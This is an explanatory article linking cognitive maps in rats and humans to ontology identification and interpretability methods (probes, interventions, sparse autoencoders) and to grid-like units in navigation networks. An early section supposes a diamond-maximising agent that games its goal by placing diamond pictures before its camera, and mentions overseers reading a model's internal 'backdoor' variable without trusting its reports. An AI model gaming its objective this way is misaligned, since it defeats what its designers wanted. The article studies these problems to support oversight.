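# Do neural networks form cognitive maps like humans, and does that help to find human concepts inside them?

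## What is ontology identification, and how are a network's concepts read?

A cognitive map is an internal representation of how places or items relate to one another. It can be used to infer relations that were never directly experienced, such as a shortcut between two familiar streets. Researchers first studied cognitive maps in animals and people, and have since looked for similar maps in artificial neural networks, partly in the hope that a network that organises the world as people do will be easier to understand. That hope is relevant to ontology identification, the AI safety problem of finding what in an agent's ontology corresponds to a concept that people state in their own terms. An agent's ontology is the set of variables and categories it uses to describe the world.

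### The diamond example

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, considers an agent whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. It uses diamond because the definition seems precise, since one can count the carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. But the programmers may not know what diamond ultimately consists of. A carbon nucleus has six protons, protons consist of quarks, and something else may lie beneath quarks. Even programmers with perfect physics may not know how the agent's model represents diamond. For example, the agent might have learned from camera data one very large program that predicts the next image. A simulation of every atom in the room might be somewhere in that program, and nobody would know where to look for the number of diamonds.

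If the goal is defined by what the agent sees, an agent that scores points for pictures of diamonds can put pictures of diamonds in front of its camera. Forcing a human ontology on the agent can also go wrong. Arbital gives the example of an agent that can only consider hypotheses about classical atoms but runs in a quantum universe. As quantum evidence accumulates, its simplest remaining hypothesis might be that an enormous computer, made of classical atoms, simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's camera. The agent would then try to maximise diamond in the imaginary world outside that computer, because carbon made of classical atoms exists only there.

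An agent that can revise its ontology avoids this problem but faces another. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considered an agent with a utility function U, which gives each state of the world a score. The programmers defined U for the states of an old ontology, but the agent now prefers a new one, in which U has no meaning. De Blanc proposed a function φ that translates each new state back into old states, so that the agent can score a new state s by U(φ(s)).

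De Blanc's test case is an agent that believes a corridor has four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end, then learns that there are five. He searched for φ and a translation in the opposite direction that would let each model simulate the other as closely as possible. To test this, he translated a state, predicted the effect of one step, translated the result back, and compared it with the direct prediction. The best φ matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, and split the middle square about evenly between the two old interior squares. The agent therefore still walks to the right-hand end, as intended. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and said it would take too much computation for large ontologies. It also needs a complete list of states for both models in advance, which a trained neural network doesn't provide.

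A revolution in physics could make an agent lose track of diamond, but according to Arbital, a more ordinary cause will probably come much earlier, when the agent finds a more efficient way to represent things it already knew about. Some translations also require a judgement that no formula supplies, such as whether diamond made of carbon-14, which has two extra neutrons, counts as diamond. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a University of Tartu thesis, argues that the name covers many different problems that need different methods. Some concern the level of detail in a model, and others concern physical or social context.

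### Why it matters beyond diamonds

Most of what people want is harder to define than diamond. In *The Pointers Problem*, alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that human values depend on latent variables, which are quantities in a model that help explain observations but that nobody observes directly. For example, a parent wants a child to be happy, and a convincing smile is only evidence of happiness. To pursue the child's happiness, an AI needs something in its own model that corresponds to that happiness. There may be no such thing, as in Wentworth's extreme example of a person who cares about the happiness of ghosts.

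The same gap affects anyone who wants to check what a model represents as true. If overseers could find the variable for "this code contains a backdoor", they could read it without relying on the model's report. Researchers call this aim eliciting latent knowledge.

A human-like map inside the model would plausibly help with both tasks, since the translation from human terms would be short and would follow a structure that people already know. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (June 2024), Wentworth writes that many technical approaches to alignment stay open if most human concepts translate faithfully into a strong AI's ontology, and that he expects almost all of them to fail otherwise. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing pessimist about AI alignment, replied that he expects some overlap on purely predictive matters such as electrons, but much less on concepts, including human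 values, whose boundaries depend on the mind that holds them. If he is right, a map of cities is one of the easier things for a network to share with us, and finding one is only weak evidence that the network has anything like our concept of harm.

### Activation vectors and directions

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the design behind current language models. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and revises that list through a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates each token's list with information from other tokens' lists, in proportions that the network computes for each input. A further step then transforms each list separately. A language model converts the final list into a probability for every possible next token. The list that a network computes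 at one layer, for one input or one word, is called an activation vector.

A single entry in the list seldom means anything by itself, because one artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Directions are more promising. In some early language models, the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" was close to the difference between those for "man" and "woman", as if one direction stood for gender. The claim that networks represent concepts as directions is called the linear representation hypothesis, and the evidence for it is mixed. GloVe, for example, is a set of static word embeddings, which means that each word has one vector, computed from the words that occur near it, and keeps that vector in every sentence. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that GloVe answered 75% of one set of analogy questions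 correctly but fewer than 30% of a larger set. Some concepts also take other shapes. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, for instance.

### Fitting a probe

A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a named quantity from activation vectors. To test for latitude, say, a researcher feeds a thousand city names into a language model and records the activation vector h for each name at some layer. The researcher then looks for a list of weights w and a constant b such that

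predicted latitude = w · h + b

comes as close as possible to the true latitudes, usually by minimising the squared errors. What counts is the score on cities that played no part in the fitting. The usual score is R-squared:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

A perfect probe scores 1. A probe that does no better than always guessing the average latitude scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. When a probe predicts a category, such as whether a statement is true, researchers mostly report accuracy instead.

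A failed probe is only weak evidence that a network lacks the information. The network may encode it nonlinearly, or the researcher may have probed for the wrong variable. Lee and colleagues note that in a network trained on the board game Othello, linear probes did poorly at telling black discs from white but very well at telling the current player's discs from the opponent's.

A successful probe deserves equal suspicion, because it can succeed by memorising each word's label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the standard check, a control task that gives each word a random label. If a probe learns the random labels about as well as the real ones, its success provides no evidence about the concept.

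### What the input already gives away

Names also leak information. A village whose name begins with "Llan" is probably in Wales, and a probe can pick up that spelling from the activation vector even if the network has computed nothing geographical. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading every probe score against two reference points. The floor is the score already reachable from simple features of the input, without the model's computation. The ceiling is the best score that the full input could support. Garg calls the distance between them the headroom, and the share of it that the probe recovers is

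U = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In an invented example, a probe for latitude scores 0.80, the floor set by the letters of the names alone is 0.60, and the ceiling is 1. Then U = (0.80 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.50, so the probe achieves half of the possible gain over the floor. The same score would give U = 0.78 if the floor were 0.10, and U = 0 if it were 0.80.

Real scores also vary this much. Garg probed scGPT, a network trained on gene activity in single cells, for a quantity that depends partly on how much a gene's activity varies between cells. The probe scored 0.81 on one dataset and only 0.57 on another, but the floors were 0.60 and 0.13, so it recovered similar shares of the headroom, 57% and 52%. In a separate experiment, small transformers estimated an average effect from several noisy studies. When Garg changed the kind of data, the raw score for one internal quantity dropped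 from 0.64 to 0.40, and the ceiling dropped from 0.82 to 0.47. U went from 0.78 to 0.82, so the network was doing about as well as before with data that contained less information, although the raw score alone made the representation look worse.

U depends on the choice of floor, so Garg recommends fixing the floor before looking at the scores. Letter counts and static word embeddings detect different kinds of leak. The embeddings reflect that a town's name often appears near "fjord" or "desert", but they involve no processing of the sentence at hand. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) uses GloVe and two similar sets of vectors as a baseline for probes of geography. The ceiling is unknown for most language-model probes, and Garg generally sets it to 1, which can only make U smaller.

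### Interventions

Even a high U does not show that the network uses the quantity. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations and check whether the network's behaviour changes as predicted.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) contains unusually clean examples. For each word in the vocabulary of the company's model Claude, researchers found a pattern of activity that makes the model more likely to produce that word later. They then asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The pattern for "spider" appeared partway through the layers, although the word is in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. In another test, they replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" while the model answered questions about the country's capital, language, continent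 and currency, and all four answers changed to the correct ones for China. This is close to ideal for someone trying to locate "the country under discussion" in a model's ontology, because several computations use the same variable.

Editing a concept did not always change every use of it. After the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model read a Spanish passage, it identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in fluent Spanish.

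Interventions can also show that an easily decodable quantity matters less than it seems. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained tiny transformers on nested brackets, where the network must match each closing bracket to the most recent one still open. Probes could read the nesting depth from the activations, with a correlation of about 0.67 between predicted and true depth on harder versions of the task. Deleting the depth direction on those versions did not reduce accuracy. Blocking a single attention link, from the closing bracket back to its partner, cut accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with about one point for a randomly chosen link. Further tests suggested that the deleted directions help to steer attention, so the network may still make some use of depth. Tiwari, Davis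 and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found that in language models, too, the features that line up best with a probe for truth are not necessarily the ones that drive the model's answers.

Edits can also give misleading results. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes a known case in which an edit changed the answer through a route that is normally inactive, so the experiment worked but the explanation was wrong. Conversely, if two routes carry the same information, deleting one may change nothing, even though the network normally uses it.

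### Searching without labels

A probe finds only what the researcher thought to ask for. This is awkward for ontology identification, where the worry is precisely that the model's categories may differ from ours. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained without labels to split activations into many features, few of them active at once. It approximates each activation vector x as a weighted sum of directions,

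x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

in which almost all the weights z are zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many features. The researcher then looks at the texts that activate a feature and gives it a label, such as "legal terminology".

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Three of four leading autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance. On real language models, the team compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions whose key parts stayed at or near random values. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary ones, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on a test of targeted edits. Good scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence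 that an autoencoder has found the model's own categories.

Sparse autoencoders also learn different features on repeated runs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random starting point, and in one large case just 30% of features recurred. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give a more hopeful reading, in which the stable features carry most of the useful signal and the unstable ones are different ways of dividing the same small region of activation space. Their reading preserves much of the method's value, but it doesn't support the idea that each feature is a natural unit of the model's ontology.

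A newer tool produces prose instead of a list of features. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), one copy of a language model describes an activation vector in words, and a second copy tries to rebuild the vector from the description. The descriptions are easy to read but sometimes false, so Anthropic looks for recurring themes in them and for supporting evidence from independent methods.

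### Likeness and usefulness

None of these tools requires the network to resemble a brain. A network might store latitude and longitude along two directions that correspond to nothing in any animal, and a probe fitted to a few hundred labelled cities would still find them. Whether a network's map is like a human one depends on how it is arranged, meaning which items are neighbours and what someone could infer from the layout without being told. Such a map helps to find human concepts if it lets researchers use fewer labels or extend a probe to cases that nobody can label. Researchers can test this by running the same search without relying on the similarity and comparing the results. They could easily find that the map doesn't help. A model might group animals much as people do without its overseers being able to tell which part of that arrangement, if any, governs what it does when someone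 tells it to keep an animal from harm.

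## What is a cognitive map in an animal or human brain?

In the 1930s, many psychologists explained a rat's progress through a maze as a chain of habits. In their view, a rat turns left at a junction because food has followed that turn before, and each reward strengthens the link between seeing the junction and turning left. The American psychologist Edward Tolman thought that rats also learn the layout of the maze. To test this, he needed situations in which a rat that knew the layout would act differently from one that had only habits.

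### Tolman's mazes

EBSCO's *Cognitive maps* describes Tolman's work on latent learning, learning that has no visible effect until there is some use for it. Three groups of rats ran through a maze once a day. The first group found food at the end on every run and steadily made fewer wrong turns. The second never found food and improved only a little. The third found no food for ten days and did about as badly as the second group. On the eleventh day these rats found food, and a day later they did about as well as the rats that had always found it. A single reward can't build a long chain of habits, so the third group must have learned much of the maze before finding any food.

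The result counts against the view that learning requires reward, but it can be explained without a map, because a rat could have learned which junction follows which without any idea of where the food lay. In 1946, Tolman and his colleagues addressed this by training rats to cross a round table and follow an alley that led to food by several turns. They then blocked the alley and opened a fan of new paths around the table. According to Public Radio East's *Of Rats and Men* (2013), rats that had only learned which exit led to food should have taken path 9 or 10, the closest matches to the old alley. More rats chose path 6, which pointed towards the food, than any other path.

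The famous shortcut result is less solid than its reputation suggests. A lamp stood near the food, so the rats may simply have headed for the light. Later experiments with similar mazes gave less clear results. Psychology textbooks tend to leave these out, according to *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps*. In 1996 one critic, Benhamou, proposed dropping the assumption that mammals can form cognitive maps.

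Tolman wrote of a "tentative, cognitive-like map of the environment". Mapping as Process' *Cognitive Maps in Bemazed Rats, and Humans* describes his distinction between a narrow strip map, which covers little more than one route, and a broad, comprehensive map. Either will get a rat to its food, and the difference appears only when something in the maze changes. Good performance on a familiar task is therefore poor evidence that a rat, or anything else, has a comprehensive map.

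### Place cells, grid cells and path integration

More direct evidence came in 1971, when John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky used electrodes to record from the rat hippocampus, a region deep in the brain that also matters for memory. They reported neurons that fired only when the rat was in a particular part of its enclosure. O'Keefe named them place cells. In an open enclosure, a place cell fires at its location whichever way the rat is facing, and it often continues to do so after experimenters remove a landmark or change the lighting, so it responds to more than a particular view. Other neurons, called head-direction cells, act as a compass, each firing when the animal faces a certain way.

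In 2005, researchers found grid cells in the entorhinal cortex, the main gateway to the hippocampus. A grid cell fires at many locations that form a hexagonal lattice across the floor. The lattices of neighbouring grid cells have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted relative to one another. Other groups of grid cells have wider or narrower spacing. One lattice can't identify an animal's position, because the same cell fires in dozens of places, but a combination of lattices with different spacings can.

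Nothing on the floor of a bare box is spaced like a hexagonal lattice. The regularity probably comes from path integration, in which an animal keeps track of its position by adding up its own movements:

new position = old position + speed × time × direction

An animal that walks 3 metres east and then 4 metres north can work out, even in the dark, that its starting point is 5 metres away in a straight line. This is called path integration. Small errors in each step add up, so the animal's estimate of its position drifts until contact with a wall or landmark corrects it.

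The lattice is less rigid than usually described. When experimenters stretched a familiar box, the grid stretched about half as much as the box did, as if the cells were averaging the distance walked with the distance from the walls. Grids also bend in irregular rooms. In a maze of parallel corridors that forced rats to run back and forth, the lattice broke into a pattern that repeated from corridor to corridor.

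When a rat enters a different room, some of its place cells fall silent, others start firing, and others fire in a new location that has no obvious relation to the old one. Neuroscientists call this remapping. Two place cells that fired in neighboring locations in one room may fire at opposite ends of the next. A probe fitted to place cells in the old room would therefore be useless in the new one, although the rat finds its way around both. Grid cells preserve part of their code between rooms. Their lattices may shift and rotate together, but cells with the same spacing keep their positions relative to one another.

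The rodent map looks like a patchwork of local maps rather than one continuous map. In one experiment, rats explored four identical compartments along a corridor. When the researchers turned one compartment from white to black, the place cells remapped only there. In another experiment, opening and closing doors between rooms changed which routes were possible but had no detectable effect on place cells. How the brain joins the local maps is still unclear.

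### From places to concepts

Tolman ended his 1948 paper by extending the idea to human social life, in an argument he called "cavalier and dogmatic". In a more careful modern version, *What Is a Cognitive Map?*, Behrens, Muller and colleagues treat cognitive maps as a way of organising any kind of knowledge for flexible behaviour, with physical space as one case.

Aronov, Nevers and Tank (2017), in *Mapping of a non-spatial dimension by the hippocampal/entorhinal circuit*, tested this with sound. Rats held down a joystick while a tone rose from 2 kilohertz, and earned water by letting go when the tone was between 15 and 22 kilohertz. The tone rose at varying speeds, so the rats couldn't rely on timing. During the task, 40% of the 2,208 neurons recorded in the hippocampus and 51% of the 1,164 recorded in the entorhinal cortex changed their firing. Some fired around a particular pitch, much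 as a place cell fires at a particular spot. When the researchers played the same tones outside the task, only 1.7% of hippocampal cells responded, compared with 31% of the same cells during the task.

About a quarter of the place cells and a third of the grid cells took part, so one population of neurons serves both tasks. But other cells in the same regions were more likely to take part, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that place and grid cells are specialised for mapping and were now mapping pitch. A sceptical review, *Do hippocampal pyramidal cells respond to nonspatial stimuli?*, notes that only 5.5% of hippocampal cells and 9.4% of entorhinal cells followed the pitch itself, while the rest were active at other points in the task or responded more broadly. Grid cells also had too few firing fields along the pitch axis for Aronov and colleagues to check for a lattice. Pitch may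 also be partly spatial. *Brain Bases for Navigating Acoustic Features* notes that people implicitly associate higher tones with higher positions.

Studies of healthy people can't record single cells, so they look for a trace of grid cells in functional MRI, which measures blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue containing very many neurons. Since neighbouring grid cells share three axes, 60 degrees apart, their combined activity should differ slightly between movement along an axis and movement between axes. As the direction of movement φ turns through a full circle, the signal should rise and fall six times, in proportion to

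cos(6(φ − φ₀))

where φ₀ is the orientation of the lattice. Researchers usually estimate φ₀ from one part of the data and test the prediction on another. As a control, they replace the six with a five or a seven, which should give nothing.

Constantinescu, O'Reilly and Behrens (2016) looked for this signal in a two-dimensional space of bird shapes, as described in *Non-hexagonal neural dynamics in vowel space* (Kaya, Soltanipour and Treves, 2020). The dimensions were neck length and leg length. A bird that changed shape smoothly moved through the space in a direction set by the ratio of the changes in neck and leg length. Participants first learned that certain birds went with certain Christmas symbols. In the scanner, they watched a bird change for one second, imagined the change continuing for four more, and chose the symbol they would have reached. The signal had the predicted six-fold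 pattern in the entorhinal cortex, the medial prefrontal cortex and other regions that overlap with those active in virtual navigation. The pattern was consistent between sessions more than a week apart.

This result depends on a weak signal from a part of the brain that is hard to scan. Constantinescu (2016), in *Identifying hexagonally symmetric signals across the whole brain*, explains that the published brain map combines two analyses, because the cleaning method that recovered the signal in the entorhinal cortex reduced it elsewhere. Several groups have since reported similar signals. Viganò, Bayramova and colleagues (2023), in *Mental search of concepts is supported by egocentric vector representations*, used imaginary molecules, and *Grid-like entorhinal representation of an abstract value space during prospective decision making* used values that changed over time.

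Kaya and colleagues, however, found no dominant symmetry of any kind when they used scalp electrodes to record the brain activity of 22 Italian speakers listening to short glides between vowels, which also form a roughly two-dimensional space. The responses seemed to follow ordinary phonetic features instead. Because the method and the very brief stimuli differ from those of the bird study, this result is more a sign that the bird finding doesn't generalise to vowels than a failed replication.

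A more worrying null result comes from physical space, where grid cells should be easiest to detect. In *Failure to detect entorhinal grid-like signals*, Kransberg, Bråthen and colleagues (2026) registered their predictions in advance and scanned 110 people who watched themselves move through a virtual arena. They found no six-fold signal, and the data favoured its absence by factors of about 7 and 9 in the two hemispheres. A seven-fold signal was statistically significant, but grid cells can't explain it and it was probably noise. The participants spent only about 20 minutes on the task and couldn't control their movement, and Kransberg and colleagues suspect that this passive viewing is the problem. They may well be right, but if the signal depends on people controlling their movement, it is a fragile basis for claims about how they store concepts.

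The signal's function is also in doubt. In *A parietal grid-like code rotates with cognitive maps*, Yu, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) gave people a task in which several targets occasionally rotated together without warning. Participants adapted quickly by using the targets' relative positions. A grid-like code in the parietal cortex also rotated, but it lagged behind their behaviour, so it can't have enabled the quick adaptation.

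*A non-spatial account of place and grid cells* (Mok and Love, 2019) offers a rival explanation of these cells. Its model groups similar inputs into clusters and contains nothing specific to navigation. When inputs cover a two-dimensional space fairly evenly, as they do when a rat explores a box, the clusters spread out and produce patterns like those of place and grid cells. Concepts usually have more dimensions and their examples are spread unevenly, so the same procedure produces irregular clusters, which better match human categories. If Mok and Love are right, the hexagonal patterns of grid cells are a sign of evenly sampled, two-dimensional inputs, and we could infer little from their absence in a language model about whether it has organised its concepts as people do.

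### Coordinates or a graph?

O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel proposed in 1978 that the hippocampus holds a Euclidean map, in which every place has coordinates and distances obey ordinary geometry. The main alternative is a cognitive graph, which stores places as nodes and the paths between them as links, without a single coordinate system. The London Underground map is close to a graph, which makes it excellent for planning a journey but nearly useless for deciding which way to walk.

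In a map with coordinates, the distance from A to B must equal the distance from B to A, and going from A to C by way of B can't be shorter than going directly. People's distance estimates break both rules. In *Structuring Knowledge with Cognitive Maps and Cognitive Graphs*, Peer, Brunec and colleagues review studies in which people judge the same route to be longer in one direction than in the other, or remember a route as longer when it has more turns. People also remember junctions as closer to right angles than they are, sometimes so much that the remembered streets couldn't fit together. Some people can't point towards a landmark they can't see in a building they have used for years, even though they get around the building without trouble.

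In *Wormholes in virtual space*, Warren, Rothman and colleagues built a virtual hedge maze that no consistent map could represent. The maze was 11 metres across and had two invisible "wormholes" that moved participants several metres and turned the scene by 90 degrees without any visible jump. Participants walked around it wearing headsets and learned the way from a home position to each of eight objects. In the test, they walked to one object, the hedges vanished, and they had to walk straight to where another object had been.

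A map built by path integration would send them to the object's physical location, while a list of only which places connect would give them no direction. Warren and colleagues favoured a labelled graph, in which each link has a rough length and each junction a rough angle. To take a shortcut, a person with a labelled graph adds up the lengths and angles along a known route, so a route through a wormhole should put the shortcut off by about 45 degrees. The average errors in two experiments were 37 and 41 degrees. Participants didn't notice anything impossible about the maze, and about as many failed to learn it (seven) as failed to learn an ordinary version (six). In an earlier study of an ordinary maze, *From Cognitive Maps to Cognitive Graphs*, Chrastil and Warren (2014) found that people usually took the shortest route in metres even when a longer one had the same number of links, so they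 had learned something about length as well as connection.

Baumann and Mallot (2025), in *Metric information in cognitive maps*, consider how a Euclidean map could represent an impossible environment. It would have to give each place the coordinates that best fit inconsistent measurements. The resulting map would be distorted, so it could also send people off course. The wormhole experiment is therefore much stronger evidence against an accurate map than against a best-fitting one. But even distorted coordinates give the same distance in both directions, so they don't explain the asymmetries in people's estimates on their own.

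Peer and colleagues argue that people have both coordinate maps and graphs. In one of the brain-imaging studies they review, people navigated London's Soho district, and activity at the front of the hippocampus followed the straight-line distance to the goal while activity at the back followed the distance along the streets. Which form dominates seems to depend on the surroundings. Open ground and regular street grids favour coordinates, and winding streets and complicated buildings favour a graph. Both forms can also represent things other than space. For example, one can think of colleagues as points on scales of competence and warmth, or as a network of who knows whom.

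Finding each of the two forms in a network takes a different method. A linear probe for latitude looks for stored coordinates, so it could miss a network that stores only which towns are next to each other. I expect this to matter most for abstract concepts, where nobody knows the right coordinates in advance.

### Separating structure from content

Remapping suggests that the brain stores the layout of an environment partly apart from the things in it. This would let it reuse what it has learned about a layout when the things change. *Transferring structural knowledge across cognitive maps in humans and models* explains that if a map consists only of associations between particular items, nothing in it applies to new items. But different sets of items often share the same structure. Families and management chains are both hierarchies, for example, so someone who has understood one hierarchy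 can learn the next one more easily.

The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, a neural network that Whittington and colleagues published in 2020, makes this separation explicit. One part, modelled on the entorhinal cortex, holds a code for position in an abstract structure. Each action changes the code in the same way in any surroundings, so a step north followed by a step south must restore the original code. A second part receives the sensory content, such as the object at the current location. A third part, modelled on the hippocampus, quickly forms a memory that links the object to the position. To predict the sensory input after an action, the network updates the position code and retrieves the object stored with the new code.

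Whittington and colleagues trained the network on many environments with the same structure but different objects. When it then moves one step east, north, west and south in a new environment, its position code returns to its starting value. The network therefore correctly predicts the object it saw at the start, even though it has never made the last move from that spot. The actions can also be family relations such as "parent" and "sibling", and the network can then infer that someone is an aunt without having been shown that relation. After training, some units in the structural part had grid-like firing patterns. Units in the binding part resembled place cells, and they remapped when the objects changed.

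The designers built the separation of structure from content into the network and gave it the action it was taking as an input. The model is therefore good evidence that this separation is enough to produce these abilities, but much weaker evidence that a network without such help will develop the same separation.

### Places as predictions

The successor representation needs no coordinates and no separate code for structure. It describes each place by where the animal is likely to go from there. Let T be a table of transition probabilities, in which each row gives the chances of moving from one place to every other place in one step. A discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later visits count for less. The successor representation is then

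M = I + γT + γ²T² + γ³T³ + … = (I − γT)⁻¹

where I, the identity matrix, counts the place where the animal is now. Each entry of M is the expected number of present and future visits to one place, starting from another, with later visits discounted.

Take three rooms in a row, A, B and C, and an animal that moves to a neighbouring room at random at each step, with γ = 0.5. Starting in A, it counts 1 for A immediately. After one step it is certainly in B, which counts 0.5. After two steps it is in A or C with equal probability, and each gains 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. After three steps it is back in B, which gains another 0.125. Every further pair of steps adds a quarter as much as the pair before, and the totals for room A come to 1.17, 0.67 and 0.17. The full table is:

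| Starting room | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.17 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| B | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.17 | 0.67 | 1.17 |

The column for A resembles the response of a place cell, which is strongest in A and fades with distance. Peer and colleagues describe a corresponding proposal that grid cells represent the principal components of such a table, the broad patterns that account for most of its variation.

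The table also accounts for latent learning. If food worth 1 point appears in C, each room's value is its entry in the last column, so A is worth 0.17, B is worth 0.33 and C is worth 1.17. An animal in A should therefore head right. It needs no further exploration, because it built the table before there was any food. The table is asymmetric, with an entry of 0.67 from A to B and 0.33 from B to A, whereas the distance between two coordinates is the same in both directions.

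The successor representation's weakness is that it mixes the layout with the animal's habits. If the animal always walks right and then stays in C, the row for A becomes 1, 0.5 and 0.5, although the rooms haven't changed. If someone bricks up the door between B and C, the old table will still predict visits to C until the animal has learned otherwise. Tolman expected a comprehensive map to help an animal cope with this kind of change.

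### Five tests for a map in a network

Researchers have no agreed standard for when an artificial network has a cognitive map. The five tests below are working criteria, based on what made the animal evidence convincing or left it open to doubt.

1. **A probe can decode position or relation beyond the floor.** Tolman's lamp is a reminder of how easily a simple cue can do the work of a map.

2. **The code doesn't depend on the route taken.** Different paths to the same place should produce similar activation vectors. Place cells meet this standard only in part, since their firing rates in mazes also vary with where the rat has come from and where it is going.

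3. **Behaviour follows when researchers change the code.** If they move the represented position, the network should act as if it were in the new place. Brain imaging can't provide this evidence, because it only observes.

4. **The structure carries over to new contents.** A network that has learned one hierarchy or street grid should need less experience to learn another with different names in it. Grid cells are the best biological example, because they keep their relative positions from room to room.

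5. **The map supports unseen inferences.** The network should find shortcuts, detours or relations that were absent from its training and that it couldn't have copied from a similar case.

The tests don't require hexagons or Euclidean distances, and a labelled graph could pass all of them. A network could also pass some of the tests and fail others. It might hold accurate coordinates that don't affect its behaviour, or find a correct shortcut by adding up stored links without having any coordinates.

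## Do networks trained to navigate develop place and grid codes?

The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine has grid-like units partly because its designers separated structure from content in advance. A fairer test is to train an ordinary network to navigate and then examine its units. Most researchers have used recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and carry an internal state from each step to the next. Path integration suits these networks because the network only has to combine its previous state with the latest movement.

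### The first grid-like units

Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, gave a network of 100 units the speed and direction of a simulated animal at each moment. They trained the network to output the animal's x- and y-coordinates as weighted sums of the units' activity, using squared error with penalties for large weights and high activity. They then plotted each unit's average activity at every location in the arena, as neuroscientists do when they look for grid cells in rats.

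Some units were active at several spots on a regular lattice, although nothing in the inputs was periodic. Others were active along a wall or in parallel bands. The wall units appeared earlier in training than the lattice units, which is roughly the order in which border cells and grid cells appear in young rats. But the lattice depended on the shape of the arena. It was rectangular in square arenas, whereas rats' grid cells usually form hexagonal lattices even in square boxes. Cueva and Wei wondered whether a rat raised in a single square room would also have square grids.

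*Vector-based Navigation using Grid-like Representations in Artificial Agents* (Banino, Barry and colleagues, 2018), from researchers at DeepMind, reported hexagonal patterns in the same year. The network received the forward and turning speed of an animal in a square arena 2.2 metres wide, and was trained to predict the activity of simulated place cells and head-direction cells instead of coordinates. After 15 seconds of wandering, its estimate of position was off by 16 centimetres on average, compared with 91 for an untrained network. In the layer before the output, 129 of 512 units had a hexagonal pattern stronger than expected by chance. The spacings of these patterns fell into three clusters, and spacing increased about 1.5 times from each cluster to the next, which is within the range for rodents. The share of grid-like units averaged 23% over 100 repeats. The patterns disappeared without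 regularisation such as dropout, which silenced a random half of the layer at each step.

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023) found in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* that the DeepMind units scored no higher for hexagonal symmetry than smoothed random noise. They then trained a simpler recurrent network whose units, like real neurons, couldn't have negative firing rates. They also changed the simulated place cells in the target so that each was positive near its own location and slightly negative in a ring around it, an arrangement called centre-surround. Many units in this network developed very regular hexagonal grids. With a small penalty on its recurrent weights, the network also kept track of position well outside the arena where it had trained.

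### How the target shapes the lattice

Sorscher and colleagues explain the hexagons with the mathematics of waves. The network has to build the place-cell pattern from its hidden units with as little activity as possible. It needs the least activity when those units have wave-like patterns across the arena, at the frequencies that are strongest in the place-cell pattern.

An invented example in one dimension shows why the surround matters. Suppose that the similarity between the target patterns for two places depends on their distance, and that it has the shape of a bell curve of width 1 minus another that is twice as wide and half as high. Up to a constant, the strength of a wave with frequency k, which is 2π divided by the wavelength, is then

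S(k) = e^(−k²/2) − e^(−2k²)

This is largest at k ≈ 0.96, so the strongest wave repeats about every 6.5 widths. Without the second bell curve, only the first term remains, and it is largest at k = 0, where there is no wave.

The surround therefore sets a wavelength, but in two dimensions waves of that length can run in any direction. Firing rates cannot be negative, and this constraint favours combinations of three waves whose directions are 60 degrees apart. The peaks of such a combination form a hexagonal lattice. Sorscher and colleagues obtained the same hexagons from a network that took place-cell activity as input and did no path integration.

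That last result supports the theory, but it casts doubt on the claim that path integration produces grid cells. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained more than 11,000 networks to path integrate, varying the architecture, the target and many other settings. Most learned the task, with errors below 10 centimetres. Few had even one unit that passed the threshold for a possible grid cell, although the search concentrated on settings that had produced grids before. Networks whose targets were coordinates or plain bell-shaped place cells didn't develop grids. Grids depended on place-cell targets with a very specific kind of surround. The Sorscher group had used this surround in its code but described a slightly different one in its papers.

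Even the right kind of surround did not reliably produce grids. In a dense search of the range in which the theory allows grids, one of 1,086 runs did better than the surround in the original code, and two more runs with the same settings but different random starting points did not. The target width the researchers chose also set the spacing of the grid, and almost every network had a single spacing, whereas a rat has several. When Schaeffer and colleagues made the place cells in the target more realistic by giving them various sizes and several preferred locations, the grids disappeared, although the networks tracked position as accurately as before.

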